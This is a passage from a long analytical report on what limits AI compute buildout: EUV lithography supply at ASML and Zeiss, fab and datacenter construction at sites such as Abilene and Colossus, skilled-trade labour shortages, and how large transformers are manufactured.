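A chipmaker can't make more leading-edge wafers than its EUV machines can print, however quickly it builds a fab. ASML's newest ordinary EUV model prints 230 wafers an hour, up from 160 for its predecessor, according to the *Strategic report* in its 2025 annual report. Running nonstop, it would print about two million wafers a year. Suppose it manages half that, because machines stop for repairs and test wafers and the finest layers need more light than the rating assumes. If each wafer goes through an EUV machine 20 times, one machine can support 50,000 finished wafers a year, or about 4,200 a month. A fab that makes 100,000 wafers a month would need 24 machines.

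### How many machines ASML makes

ASML's *Financial performance* gives the number of EUV machines sold in 2024 and 2025. For later years, the best figures are the production capacities that ASML announced in July 2026. These cover only ordinary machines, not High NA machines, a newer type that prints finer lines.

| Year | Ordinary EUV machines | High NA machines | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|---|
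| 2024 | 42 | 2 | Sales |
| 2025 | 44 | 4 | Sales |
| 2026 | about 65 | – | Capacity |
| 2027 | about 85 | – | Planned capacity |
| 2028 | about 110 | – | Capacity under study |

The 2026 figure is how many machines ASML could build, and actual sales may be lower. Sales can also lag behind deliveries, because ASML sometimes ships a machine before the final tests and counts it as sold only after the customer accepts it.

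The number of machines sold also understates the growth. ASML sold 9% more EUV machines in 2025 than in 2024, but its EUV revenue grew 39%, partly because most of the ordinary EUV machines it sold were the faster, more expensive model, according to Equibles' *Earnings Call Transcript*.

ASML had sold roughly 300 EUV machines by the end of 2025. The 260 in the table for 2026 to 2028 would bring the total to about 560. If the old machines average 160 wafers an hour and the new ones 230, the industry's EUV printing capacity would grow to about 2.2 times its 2025 level in three years, or 31% a year.

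In October 2026 ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, said that the company's planned supply for 2027 and 2028 would not fully meet chipmakers' demand and that it was looking at ways to exceed the 30% increase for 2028 (Evertiq, *ASML expects demand to outstrip supply in 2027 and 2028*, 2026). But the shortfall is based on customers' forecasts, which can change before ASML delivers the machines, as Nordqvist pointed out in *ASML weighs more capacity after a record €11.7 billion quarter* (2026).

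A shortage of EUV machines limits the total output of leading-edge chips. AI companies can still get more chips by outbidding phone and laptop makers for wafers, but only until they have most of the supply.

### What holds back production

About 80% of what goes into ASML's machines comes from suppliers, and the company has about 5,100 of them. Two are German companies: Zeiss, which makes the mirrors, and Trumpf, which makes the laser that hits the tin droplets.

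Zeiss has to shape each mirror to within a fraction of a nanometre. It repeatedly polishes and measures the surface, removing material where it is too high, then coats it with the thin layers that reflect EUV light. The measuring instruments are as specialised as the mirrors, so Zeiss has to build more of them before it can make many more mirrors. Mirror production therefore depends mostly on special equipment, but also on people who can run it and the time that repeated polishing takes.

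ASML is helping to pay for the expansion. According to the blog longform.social, its loans for Zeiss's capital spending reached €1.9 billion at the end of 2025, up from €1.4 billion a year earlier. The blog concludes that Zeiss's capacity limits ASML's, which would be true if mirrors were the scarcest part. The loans suggest that ASML is worried about mirror supply, but another part could still run short first.

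Skilled crews take four or five months to assemble each machine, but assembly time alone doesn't limit output, because ASML builds many machines at once. At four and a half months each, building 65 machines a year means having about 24 in assembly at any time, and 110 a year means about 41. If ASML cut the time to three months, the same assembly bays would turn out 50% more machines, as long as the parts arrived. Shipping machines early also saves bay time, because some final tests then take place in the customer's fab.

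Floor space doesn't seem to be limiting ASML yet. On its July earnings call, the company said that all its planned increases fit into its existing buildings and need no new cleanroom, and that it would work with its suppliers to meet any further demand (Statementdog, *艾司摩爾 (ASML) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿*, 2026).

Skilled people are harder to add. ASML writes that engineers with the right expertise are scarce and typically can't be hired from other industries, that more complex machines take longer to learn, and that its suppliers have the same trouble. When demand is high, ASML may also have to put production ahead of research, which could delay better machines.

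AI should help with some of this work. ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, wrote that the company already uses AI to work out the best order for production phases. An AI system that took over engineers' paperwork and fault-finding would give them more time on the assembly floor, much as it would in maintenance, but it would not polish mirrors or align lasers.

Some of the limit is commercial. ASML's sales of lithography machines of all types fell from 449 in 2023 to 327 in 2025, even as EUV sales held up. The company warns that it would struggle to cut costs quickly in a downturn, so it has reason not to expand for customers who might cancel. Customers could remove much of that risk by paying in advance. ASML sold 44 EUV machines in 2025 and plans capacity for 65 in 2026, which suggests that output can grow by nearly half in a year when the company is confident of demand. Whether output could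 double in a year probably depends more on Zeiss and a few other suppliers than on ASML.

### More wafers from each machine

ASML took years to reach the 1,000-watt light source it demonstrated in 2025. The first prototype machine had a one-watt source and printed wafers very slowly. The 250-watt source of 2018 was enough for 125 wafers an hour, and a 500-watt prototype followed in 2022.

Some of the early gains came from flattening the droplets and from stopping the plasma's light from feeding back into the laser. For the 1,000-watt source, engineers raised the droplet rate, strengthened the laser and changed how the plasma forms. Jayson Stewart, who leads source research, expects a commercial version to take some time.

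Doubling the light less than doubles the output, because the machine also spends time swapping wafers and moving the stage between exposures. At 230 wafers an hour, each wafer takes 15.7 seconds. If five of those seconds go to swapping and moving, twice as much light would halve the other 10.7, for a total of 10.3 seconds per wafer. That is about 350 wafers an hour, a gain of roughly 50%. To double output, ASML would also have to speed up the stages.

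AI is already shortening part of the design work. ASML says that a neural network could cut the time to simulate gas flow through one component of the light source from 24 hours to seconds, letting engineers explore many more designs. They still have to build the promising ones and test them by firing lasers at tin.

Chipmakers can also upgrade the machines they have. ASML's service and upgrade sales rose again in the third quarter of 2026, to €3.3 billion. Upgrades need parts and field engineers but no new construction, so they are probably the quickest way to get more EUV capacity. Once every machine has the upgrades, though, chipmakers can't add more capacity this way.

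### Fewer EUV exposures, or none

A fab can also stretch its machines by printing less with them. When lines are too fine for a single EUV exposure, engineers split the pattern between two masks and print it in two passes. A High NA machine can often do it in one. NA stands for numerical aperture, a measure of how wide a cone of light the optics collect, and the finest line a machine can print is

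line width = k × wavelength / NA

where k depends on the process and is usually about 0.3. With EUV light of 13.5 nanometres, an ordinary machine (NA 0.33) gets down to about 12 nanometres and a High NA machine (NA 0.55) to about 7.

In July 2026, ASML's *High NA EUV reaches new readiness milestone with first high-volume Logic product* (2026) announced that Intel was using High NA machines to make some of its Panther Lake processors in volume. Intel has qualified certain 18A layers on both High NA and ordinary EUV machines, with matching yields. This shows that High NA machines work in a real fab, but not that they save EUV capacity, since ordinary machines can also pattern the same layers.

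But a High NA machine costs around €350 million, compared with €170 million to €200 million for an ordinary one, according to Heise's *Lithography systems*. If the two ran at the same speed, High NA would have to replace about two exposures with one to pay for itself. It also prints only half the usual area at a time, so the largest AI chips need two exposures side by side. High NA machines also need larger mirrors from Zeiss, so making more of them could mean making fewer ordinary ones.

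Etching can also save printing steps. Applied Materials, an American toolmaker, sells a machine that stretches printed shapes in one direction with an angled beam, so a fab can print a pattern once and then pull the ends of the lines closer together. Still, EUV use is growing overall. Heise reports that memory makers are using it for more and more layers, and ASML called the combination of new factories and extra layers a "perfect storm" of demand.

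Chipmakers can avoid EUV by using deep ultraviolet (DUV) lithography, an older method that uses light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres. The best DUV machines put water between the lens and the wafer to sharpen the image, but they still need three or four exposures for a pattern that EUV prints in one. TSMC's first 7-nanometre process did not use EUV. Chinese chipmakers have kept refining DUV because they can't buy EUV machines, which need an export licence.

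The extra exposures take time and lower yield, because each needs its own etching and cleaning and has to line up with the others. If a fab replaced 20 EUV exposures with 60 DUV ones, and each of the 40 extra exposures ruined 0.5% of the chips, it would lose 18% of them (1 − 0.995⁴⁰). The supply of DUV machines is also limited. ASML can make about 130 of the water-based type in 2026 and plans to raise that number by 30% in 2027, the same rate as for EUV.

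No rival method is close to replacing EUV at the leading edge. ASML names Canon and Nikon as its main competitors, but only in DUV. Canon also sells a machine that stamps the pattern into a soft coating without EUV light, but the stamp touches the wafer, so dirt and wear are a constant problem. In December 2025, Reuters reported that a Chinese team had built a prototype that produced EUV light but had not yet made working chips, and that the government wanted chips from it by 2028. ASML took eight years to get from its first prototype to volume production. A follower could be faster, since it knows the method works and may hire people with experience.

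AI might speed up research on all of these alternatives. A new printing method would then have to go through the same stages as EUV did, including building a supply chain for its parts and ramping up production in a chipmaker's fab.

### What it takes to build a fab

Lithography machines need somewhere to go, and a chipmaker usually orders them while the building is still under construction.

Building a fab begins with excavation, piles and a thick concrete base. The cleanroom floor above it is a heavy slab that damps vibration, with a grid of holes to let air through. Much of this stage is manual work with heavy equipment, interrupted by waits for concrete to harden. Contractors pour the slab in sections so that crews can start the next one while the last one sets.

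Once the roof is on, crews seal the building and fit the ceiling with fans and filters. Air flows down past the tools, through the floor and back up to the fans. From this point, workers wear cleanroom suits, wipe down whatever they bring in, and work more slowly. The air has to pass a particle count before crews can bring in the sensitive tools. If it fails, they have to find the leak or clean the room again.

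Pipework is probably the most demanding part of building a fab. A fab needs extremely pure water, dozens of gases and liquid chemicals, vacuum lines, and exhaust systems that make the waste gases safe. Some of the gases are poisonous or catch fire in air, so a bad joint can be dangerous as well as a source of contamination. Welding machines already make many of the joints in the gas lines, but a fitter has to cut the tubes, line them up and hang them. Crews then test for leaks and flush the lines until hardly any moisture or particles remain. More crews can shorten the fitting, but they can't speed up the flushing of each line.

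Then crews connect the tools, often in a crowded space under the cleanroom floor. The connections differ from tool to tool, which is one reason robots have made little progress on this work. The 2023 delay at TSMC's first Arizona fab happened at this stage.

AI can help most with planning. Software can find pipes routed through the same spot before anyone cuts the steel, and can reorder each day's work when a delivery is late. Moving work off the site saves more time. Suppose the structure takes six months and the pipework then takes eight, for a total of 14. If a workshop prefabricates five months' worth of the pipework while the structure goes up, crews need only three more months on site, and the total falls to nine. But the design has to be final much earlier, and late changes cost more.

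### Why some countries build faster

The widest comparison of construction times is John VerWey's *No Permits, No Fabs* (2021), published by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. It covers fabs built around the world between 1990 and 2020, which took an average of 682 days from the start of construction to the start of production. The average was 584 days in Japan, 620 in South Korea, 654 in Taiwan, 701 in China and 736 in the United States. Southeast Asia was slowest, at 781.

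These gaps are much smaller than the one in Exyte's estimate, in which an American fab takes twice as long to build as a Taiwanese one. Over the whole 30 years, the United States was only 82 days, or 13%, slower than Taiwan. But the average American construction time rose from about 665 days in the 1990s to 918 in the 2010s, so a comparison of recent projects would show a wider gap. The United States built few fabs in the 2010s, and a couple of projects that their owners slowed down for lack of demand could have raised the average.

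American builders once finished fabs in about the time Taiwan takes, and concrete doesn't harden more slowly in Arizona now than it did in 1995, so explanations such as curing time can't account for Exyte's gap. Fabs have become larger and more complicated, but that happened in Taiwan as well. Lost practice and slow permits both remain plausible explanations.

TSMC's fab in Kumamoto, Japan, is a useful comparison with Arizona because TSMC built both abroad. Construction in Kumamoto began in April 2022, with crews working day and night, and the fab opened 22 months later, in February 2024. Volume production started at the end of that year, after about 32 months. The first Arizona fab took about three and a half years. Not all of the difference comes from how the two were built, because Kumamoto makes older types of chips that don't need EUV and are easier to produce.

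Working day and night roughly triples the hours available on a site, but it also takes about three times as many workers, and skilled pipefitters are hard to find even for one shift. Robots could help more by filling the extra shifts than by changing how any single task is done. A robot that laid pipe at half a fitter's speed would still speed up the work if it ran through the night, when the site would otherwise be empty.

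### The Terafab as a test

Elon Musk's Terafab should eventually show how far money and urgency can shorten the time it takes to build and ramp up a fab, but it was still a plan in April 2026. For now, TSMC's new fab in Tainan is a better guide to how fast an experienced company can do this in its home country.

Press accounts of the Terafab have mentioned output of 100,000 wafers a month at first and eventually a million. On the earlier assumptions, making 100,000 a month would take 24 EUV machines, more than a third of ASML's 2026 capacity. At €200 million each, they would cost €4.8 billion, about a tenth of the $55 billion or more that LaPedus suggested for the project, so money would not be the difficulty. Making a million a month would take 240 machines, nearly all that ASML might build from 2026 to 2028.

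Musk could offer ASML more than its other customers do, or pay years in advance. An advance payment could help ASML and Zeiss expand, which would increase the world's supply of lithography machines after a few years. Paying more for machines that ASML is already going to build would only move them from TSMC, Samsung or Intel to the Terafab, whose staff would have to learn to run them.

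## Wiring, cooling and commissioning a datacenter

AI chips need a building with power and cooling before anyone can use them, and electricians and pipefitters do much of the work of supplying both. One of the best-documented large sites is in Abilene, Texas, where Crusoe is the developer, Oracle owns the chips and OpenAI uses them.

### From cleared ground to first servers

In March 2024, about 25 people flew to Crusoe's office in San Francisco to plan the design and schedule together, according to *Project Team Pushes Limits on Abilene Data Center Job* in the construction trade magazine ENR. Engineers had two weeks to produce enough of the structural design to order steel, and less than six weeks for the detailed models. Crews were clearing land by the end of May.

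Each building is a single-storey shed of about 44,000 square metres, with four data halls joined by a central utility hall. Workers pour the foundations, bolt the steel frame together and hang metal wall panels. DPR Construction, which runs the site, used only four types of panel. Crews hung 15 to 20 panels a day and enclosed each of the first two buildings in under eight weeks. After that, electricians and pipefitters could work inside in any weather.

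Underground cables carry power from the substation to each building, where transformers lower the voltage further. Cabinets of large breakers, called switchgear, divide the power among circuits and cut off any that develop a fault. Electricians lay the underground conduit, set the cabinets in place, pull cable between them and connect every end. They tighten each connection to a specified torque, because a loose one can overheat months later.

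When the power supply fails, batteries immediately take over the load until backup generators start. At Abilene, Crusoe also built a gas-fired power plant, partly because the existing 200-megawatt substation was too small for the expanded project.

The newest AI chips give off too much heat for air cooling alone, so coolant flows through a metal cold plate on top of each chip. Pipes carry the warmed coolant to a heat exchanger, and a second loop takes the heat to chillers or fans outside. The channels in a cold plate are so narrow that flakes of oxide or bits of solder can block them (Data Centre Review, *How to build reliable liquid cooling systems*, 2026), though the same debris would do no harm in ordinary pipes.

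Crews therefore clean the pipework before any servers are connected. In the sequence that Data Centre Review's *A cleaner start* describes, they first circulate water to check the pumps and filters. They then raise the pressure to 1.3 to 1.5 times its working level and repair any leaks. Next they circulate cleaning chemicals, drain them, rinse the pipes and immediately fill the system with coolant to keep dirt from getting back in.

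At OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, a data hall took roughly ten months from start to power-on. Crews worked in several halls at once, and when one crew finished in the first hall it moved to the third, while another moved from the second to the fourth. Oracle began delivering server racks in June 2025, and the first building was fully running by late September, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*, a timeline based on satellite images and company statements.

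### Commissioning

Engineers commission a building in numbered stages called levels. ASHRAE, the professional society for heating and cooling engineers, describes levels 1 to 5. The trade magazine Mission Critical adds a level before level 1, and the engineering firm IPS adds one after level 5.

| Level | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | The owner sets requirements and engineers review the design |
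| 1 | The manufacturer tests equipment at the factory |
| 2 | Crews check delivery and installation |
| 3 | Crews check individual components and switch on the power |
| 4 | Engineers test each system under a range of conditions |
| 5 | Engineers test all the systems together |
| 6 | The owner accepts the building |

At level 5, engineers usually use load banks, which are large heaters that draw power and give off heat as servers would. They then cause failures on purpose, for example by cutting the outside power supply, and check whether the batteries hold, the generators start and the pumps keep running. FMJ's *Beyond Traditional* notes that datacenters need more failure testing than ordinary commercial buildings, and that several parties witness the tests.

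Liquid cooling leaves little time to recover from a failure. Suppose a rack gives off 120 kilowatts and its share of the loop holds 100 litres of water. If the chillers stop while the pumps keep running, the water warms by about 0.29 degrees a second (120 / (100 × 4.2)) and is 20 degrees hotter after 70 seconds. A pump failure leaves even less time, because only the coolant inside the cold plates can absorb the heat. Berkeley Lab's *Systematic Approach for Universal Commissioning Plan for Liquid-cooled Systems* warns that an interruption in flow can damage the computers.

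Physical processes also limit how quickly testing can be done. Engineers have to wait for temperatures to settle, and after a failed test they have to repair the fault and test again. According to Mission Critical, they must verify every part of the design, so they could not shorten the job by checking a well-chosen sample.

### What share of the cost and labour this takes

One building at Abilene was estimated to cost $292 million to construct and $384 million to fit out inside, according to notes by the supercomputing specialist Glenn Lockwood. Interior work was 57% of the total, but these figures probably leave out much of the equipment Crusoe bought itself. A building this size would cost about $1.4 billion at Epoch AI's typical figure of $14 billion per gigawatt for everything except computing hardware.

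In late July 2025, 2,785 people were working on the site. The electrical contractor, Rosendin, employed more than 1,200 of them, or about 43%. The mechanical contractor, Southland Brandt, expected its workforce to pass 900.

By May of that year, workers had put about 2.75 million hours into the first two buildings, which together supply 200 megawatts to computing equipment. That is nearly 14 million hours per gigawatt, or about 6,900 people working full time for a year. The true figure is higher, because neither building was finished.

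Wages are nevertheless a small part of the total cost. If an hour of work costs $100 including overheads, 2.75 million hours cost $275 million, or about $140 million per building. Epoch AI puts the full cost of one building, chips included, at $3.9 billion, so site labour is under 4% of it. If capital costs are a fifth of that per year, as in Epoch AI's estimate for a typical site, each month of delay costs about $65 million. Crusoe could double everyone's pay and still save money overall if the building opened a little over two months sooner.

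### Why electrical and pipe work is hard to automate

Much of the work takes place in awkward positions. An electrician may have to bend a stiff, wrist-thick cable into a cabinet, line up its end with a bolt hole and tighten the bolt without damaging the insulation next to it. A pipefitter may have to join two pipes above a ceiling that already holds cable trays. Drawings show where everything should go, but an earlier crew may have hung a bracket a few centimetres off, so the next crew has to adapt.

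Written instructions cover only part of what a worker needs to know. Vertiv, a maker of power and cooling equipment, publishes a guide to flushing, filling and testing cooling pipework for installers who can already fit pipes, check for leaks and install wiring. Trade schools teach those skills, but part of the knowledge is hard to put into words.

Datacenter halls open one by one, so crews may be working near equipment that is already live, a danger most factory robots never encounter. Before touching a cable, someone has to isolate the circuit, lock the switch open and test that the cable is dead. A mistake can kill someone, and a short circuit in switchgear can destroy equipment that takes a year or more to replace.

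The law also reserves some of the work for people. Texas requires 8,000 hours of supervised work before it grants a journeyman electrician's licence. Oracle (2026) says licensed professionals do the licensed electrical work at Abilene. A robot could still do much of the physical work under a licensed electrician's supervision, so licensing would do more to set a minimum number of workers on a site than to restrict the use of machines. Inspectors would also have to accept the robot's work.

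### The labour shortage of 2026

Goldman Sachs estimates that construction employment exposed to datacenters is 319,000 above trend since 2022, up from an estimate of 212,000 in June (Lichtenberg 2026, *Goldman crunches the layoff math*). The estimate measures how far these jobs have outgrown construction in general, so it isn't a count of datacenter workers, and part of the rise could reflect weakness elsewhere in construction.

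The hours worked at Abilene allow a rough check of Goldman's figure. If American companies complete about 10 gigawatts of datacenters in 2026, as the satellite-data company SynMax expects, and each gigawatt takes 6,900 worker-years on site, the work would occupy about 69,000 people for a year, less than a quarter of Goldman's figure. Crews are also working on sites that will open later, and on power plants, substations and grid lines, but the gap is large enough to suggest that Goldman's category includes a good deal of work on other things.

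Official figures are consistent with Goldman's estimate. In November 2026, total American payrolls fell by 6,000, but nonresidential specialty trade contractors, which include electrical and plumbing firms, added 8,800 jobs. *The AI Buildout Is Now What's Powering the Job Market* (Sen, 2026) found that essentially all of the year's net job growth in construction and manufacturing came from four industries tied to datacenters, utilities and related infrastructure.

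The wage evidence is more anecdotal. Some electricians are leaving Abilene for sites that pay at least three times as much, according to a CNBC report cited in Voltgrid News' *Data Center Labor Shortage* (2026). The median American electrician earned about $62,000 in the government's 2024 wage survey, and triple that would be close to $190,000. Such offers probably include a lot of overtime and apply to people willing to travel.

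Vacancy figures also need some care. Associated Builders and Contractors, a trade group, says the industry needs 349,000 more workers in 2026, but that figure covers all American construction, not only datacenters. Google's datacenter lead spoke of "hundreds of thousands" of open skilled-trade jobs (Fore, 2026, *Google data center lead says 'hundreds of thousands' of skilled trade jobs*). Contractors and datacenter companies both benefit when more people train for these trades, so neither is a neutral source.

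The biggest projects have managed to hire. Rosendin said in 2025 that it had not struggled to fill its crews at Abilene. A year later its workers in West Texas came from 37 states, according to *Crusoe Energy's West Texas Data Center Projects Showcase Speed, Scale, and Collaboration* (Bernstein, 2026). Smaller employers have had more trouble. An Abilene homebuilder told The Texas Tribune that houses now take two months longer to build than before the datacenters came. Rich developers can outbid other employers for electricians for a while, as AI companies can outbid other buyers for wafers.

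The supply of qualified people grows slowly because training takes years. If the electrical workforce grew by 30% a year and new workers needed four years to become fully competent, only 35% of workers would be fully competent at any time, using the same formula as for fab technicians. At 10% growth, the share would be 68%.

Expanding quickly with many new workers may also make construction more dangerous. Two electricians at Abilene told TIME (2026) that safety practices there were unusually lax. A concrete delivery driver is suing DPR over an injury, and DPR declined to comment. Oracle responded that it uses regular outside audits, inspections and training. These accounts don't show whether the injury rate is higher at Abilene than at other large sites.

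### The fastest builds

The best-known fast build is Colossus, xAI's datacenter in Memphis. xAI's *Our gigafactory of compute* puts the construction time at 122 days, compared with the 24 months others had quoted. Epoch AI's timelines, which don't rely solely on xAI's claims, allow a comparison with other projects.

| Build | Site work began | Running | Months | Power for computing (MW) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
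| Colossus 1, first phase | April 2024 | September 2024 | 4 | 139 |
| Colossus 2, first cluster | February 2025 | October 2025 | 8 | 239 |
| Colossus 2, later phases | February 2025 | June 2026 | 16 | 946 |
| Abilene, Building 1 | May 2024 | September 2025 | 16 | 103 |
| Abilene, Buildings 1 and 2 | May 2024 | December 2025 | 19 | 206 |
| Abilene, all eight buildings | May 2024 | November 2026 (estimate) | 29 | 824 |

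Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* gives 131 days from the first road work to 100,000 chips, close to xAI's figure of 122. The time taken to double the cluster is harder to confirm. xAI says it took another 92 days, but its own timeline gives 276 days from groundbreaking to 200,000 chips, which leaves 154 days for the doubling. Perhaps xAI counted the 92 days from when work on the expansion began.

xAI saved time mainly by reusing a building. Electrolux had opened a factory there in 2012 and closed it in 2020, so xAI had walls, a roof and a floor from the first day. The factory had only 15 megawatts of power, according to Introl's *xAI's Memphis Colossus*, an article by a company that installs datacenter equipment. xAI brought in gas turbines instead of waiting for a full grid supply. The second substation was still not quite connected in March 2025, six months after the first 100,000 chips were running.

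A ready-made building explains only part of the difference. The whole first phase took less time than Epoch AI's 150-day default for interior work alone, so the electrical, cooling and server work, which crews did in parallel, also went fast. Lockwood cites Nvidia's statement that training started only 19 days after the first rack arrived. At Abilene, the racks were fully operational about three months after the first delivery, though training can start on part of a cluster.

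xAI bought a warehouse for Colossus 2 in March 2025 and had about 200 megawatts of cooling on site by late August. *xAI's Colossus 2* (Ontiveros, Patel and Zhou, 2025) estimated that this took six months, compared with 15 at Abilene. By Epoch AI's dates, xAI took eight months to get computers working, compared with 19 for a similar amount of computing at Abilene. xAI was about two and a half times as fast on both measures. It put its turbines across the state line in Mississippi, where regulators let it run them temporarily without a permit.

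xAI still missed its own target. In 2025 it projected one gigawatt of total power within 12 months of starting Colossus 2. With cooling and other overheads at about 30% of the power for computing, the site passed that level between April and June 2026, 13 to 16 months after the start.

### How long most sites take

Colossus is an outlier, but ordinary builds are also quick. The research firm Sightline Climate puts the typical build time at 12 to 18 months, according to Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026). Epoch AI says the largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years.

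Datacenter construction has probably become faster. SynMax's *Data Center Construction Trends* (2026) covers 138 American projects due to open in 2025, and the median project took five months less than SynMax's earlier baseline. SynMax also concludes that large sites no longer take longer than small ones, but the evidence for this is weaker because large campuses made up 94% of the sample. If that percentage counts projects, the sample included only about eight smaller ones.

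SynMax also reports that instead of waiting for its permanent buildings to be finished, Meta put computing clusters worth more than $100 million in climate-controlled tents. SynMax left these projects out of its median because of their special purpose and higher operating risk. Meta's 11 projects as a whole were still slower than the industry average.

Faster building has not prevented delays. The Financial Times used SynMax data to report that 40% of sites due in 2026 could be more than three months late, according to Tom's Hardware's *Analytics group signals possible delays at 40% of AI data center construction*. Sightline warned that up to half of the projects due worldwide could slip, but SemiAnalysis objected that Sightline's total consisted mostly of speculative projects that had not broken ground. SynMax's count partly supports this objection. Developers had announced nearly 600 projects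 for 2026, totaling more than 30 gigawatts, and SynMax expected about 200 of them to open, totaling about 10 gigawatts. Most of the shortfall therefore seems to come from projects that never started, which faster construction would not fix.

Projects with crews on site can also run late, as Abilene did. In 2025 the builders expected to power the entire campus by mid-2026. Oracle had delivered six of the eight buildings by September 2026, and Epoch AI estimates that the last two were running by November. Later buildings don't seem to have gone up faster than the first. The Texas Department of Licensing and Regulation's *Architectural Barriers Project Details Page* (2025) lists a start date of 9 June 2025 for Building 7, almost 17 months before Epoch AI estimates it opened. Building 1 took 16 months. Crews were working on six buildings at once by then, which may have cancelled out the benefit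 of what they had learned.

### Moving work into factories

At Abilene, Rosendin built 60% of the electrical infrastructure off site through a subsidiary in McKinney, Texas. Workers there can assemble cabinets, breakers and wiring on a frame in a heated building, with tools and parts within reach, and test the finished unit before it leaves. A crew at the datacenter then sets it in place and connects it. Other contractors at Abilene prefabricated the wall panels, the anchor bolt templates, and racks that carry both pipes and cables.

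Prefabrication saves calendar time, as it does in fab construction, and also makes the work more repetitive. For instance, Rosendin used only two types of underground conduit rack, and DPR says that a person who takes 20 steps into a data hall has seen all of it. That uniformity would suit robots, so electrical work is more likely to be automated in factories than on building sites.

The evidence on labour is less clear. Justin Tinoco, Rosendin's president, said that prefabrication dramatically reduced the labour needed on site, but did not say how many hours it saved. In 2025 the company expected its Abilene crew to grow to as many as 1,600 people, and the crew peaked at about 1,800. It might have been much larger without the factory, but nobody has published a comparison with a similar building wired entirely on site.

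If electricians make up 43% of a site's workforce and prefabrication removes half of their hours, total site hours fall by only about a fifth. Some of the removed hours move to the factory, where workers may get more done per hour. Workers still have to connect the modules on site, and these connections are often the awkward ones. Prefabrication also requires fixing the design early, which is hard when new generations of chips need more power and cooling per rack.

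### Robots on site

The robots on building sites today mostly do one simple task each. Hilti, a toolmaker, sells a machine that drills holes in ceilings at points taken from a digital model of the building. A worker drives it to the right area, and it drills the holes within reach. Dusty Robotics makes a robot that prints the floor plan on the concrete at full size, so crews can see where walls and equipment go. In late 2025, DeWalt announced a robot that drills datacenter floors, and claims it is up to ten times as fast as ordinary drilling.

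Drilling is a small part of the work, though. The first two buildings at Abilene have eight halls, so 2.75 million hours of labour come to about 340,000 per hall. If a hall needs 100,000 holes, nearly one per square foot, and each takes a person three minutes, drilling takes 5,000 hours, or 1.5% of the hall's total. A robot ten times as fast would cut total labour by just over 1%. It could save a larger share of calendar time if other crews were waiting for the holes.

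Solar installation suits robots better, because a solar farm repeats the same lift thousands of times on open ground. The power company AES says its Maximo robot, which lifts panels into place, can cut installation time by up to half. This helps datacenters that build solar farms for their power, but it doesn't speed up the work indoors.

Cable is hard for robots to handle. Crews already use powered winches to pull heavy cables, but people feed the cable in, guide it around bends and connect the ends. A robot doing all of that would need a sense of touch good enough to tell when a cable was about to kink or snag, and few machines have one.

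ENR and Bernstein, writing in 2025 and 2026, attribute the fast construction of the Abilene datacenter to repetition, prefabrication, large crews and early cooperation between contractors. Neither mentions construction robots. This is weak evidence, since a trade journalist might leave out a drilling robot, but robots evidently aren't essential even on one of the fastest large sites.

### Software for design, scheduling and tests

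AI is most immediately useful in planning. At Abilene, DPR uses a program called SYNCHRO that links each part of a three-dimensional model to the schedule, so supervisors can see who should be working in each zone on each day and spot clashes in advance. Ayeni and Kellner, in *The Proving Ground*, say the benefits are fewer coordination failures and less rework, but they write for Bentley Systems, which sells the program. DPR has not published how much time the program has saved. Bentley is developing a version that uses AI to flag risks to the schedule.

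At Abilene, the builders had to swap some equipment, which could have caused a 154-day delay, but 84 office staff from several companies cut the delay to 28 days by rearranging the work. Software that could draw up and compare thousands of revised schedules would help with such problems, and might have found an even better plan. It would still need accurate information about what crews had finished, and the contractors would have to agree to change their work.

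Faster design saves less time on a site like this. The detailed structural models took under six weeks of a 16-month build, so instant modelling would have shortened the build by less than 9%, and probably by much less because other work went on at the same time. The saving would be larger for an unfamiliar design, where engineers make more changes.

In commissioning, AI could write test scripts, compare thousands of sensor readings with the design and identify a valve that is opening too slowly. Catching a fault during component tests might prevent a failure in the final test, which would hold up every other system. Engineers would still have to connect the load banks, run the equipment until temperatures settled and repair whatever broke.

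## Making transformers and turbines

A datacenter that has passed all its tests can't open without a large transformer to connect it to the grid, or turbines to make its own power. Both come from a few specialised factories, and buyers order them years ahead.

Grid lines carry power at high voltage because raising the voltage tenfold cuts the current tenfold and the heat lost in the wires a hundredfold. Datacenter equipment runs at much lower voltages, so a transformer lowers the voltage using two sets of insulated copper coils around a steel core. Current in one set magnetises the core, and the changing magnetism drives a current in the other. The ratio of the voltages equals the ratio of the turns, so stepping 345,000 volts down to 34,500 takes ten turns on the high-voltage side for every turn on the other.

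### How a factory builds a large transformer

Manufacturers design most large transformers to order. *Reliable Manufacturing Process* (Vir, 2024), a customer training presentation by an engineering executive at the transformer maker Prolec GE Waukesha, describes a "high content of manual assembly" and a production cycle of 20 to 80 days.

A transformer's core is a stack of thin steel sheets, each with an insulating coating. Automatic cutting machines are now standard, according to Virginia Transformer's *Core*, but the sheets have to be stacked very precisely because gaps between them waste energy.

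Winders make the transformer's coils. A machine turns a cylinder while the winder guides paper-wrapped copper onto it, keeps the copper tight and adds spacers that leave channels for oil. At set points the winder swaps the positions of the parallel strands so that they share the current evenly. A burr on the copper can cut through the paper, and a loose coil ends up the wrong size. Winders can learn to make simple coils in months but usually need several years before they can make the largest ones alone.

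Crews then lower the coils over the legs of the core, close the top of the core with more steel, and crimp and clamp the connecting leads by hand. Like cable work in a datacenter, these jobs require skill and dexterity, but in a factory the crane and tools stay in one place.

The next step, drying, has a minimum time set by physics. The paper and pressboard in a transformer naturally hold 8 to 10% of their weight in water, which weakens the insulation, according to Virginia Transformer. Vir gives a target of less than 0.5%. If a transformer contains ten tonnes of insulation at 8% moisture, the factory has to remove about 750 kilograms of water. Workers put the whole core and coil assembly in a chamber, where hot solvent vapour heats it evenly and a vacuum draws the water out. This takes days for a large unit because the water has to diffuse through solid board, and diffusion time grows with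 the square of the board's thickness.

Once the assembly leaves the chamber, it starts to absorb moisture again, so workers have to retighten every bolt and get the assembly into its steel tank quickly. They weld or bolt on the cover, connect the leads to the terminals, check for leaks and fill the tank with oil under vacuum. Then they wait again, because trapped gas bubbles could make the transformer fail its high-voltage tests. If the transformer fails a test, crews may have to drain, open and repair it, then dry it a second time.

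These waits set a minimum time for making each transformer, but they don't limit the factory's total output. A chamber that holds one transformer for four days can dry about 90 a year, and a second chamber doubles that.

### Most of the wait is a queue

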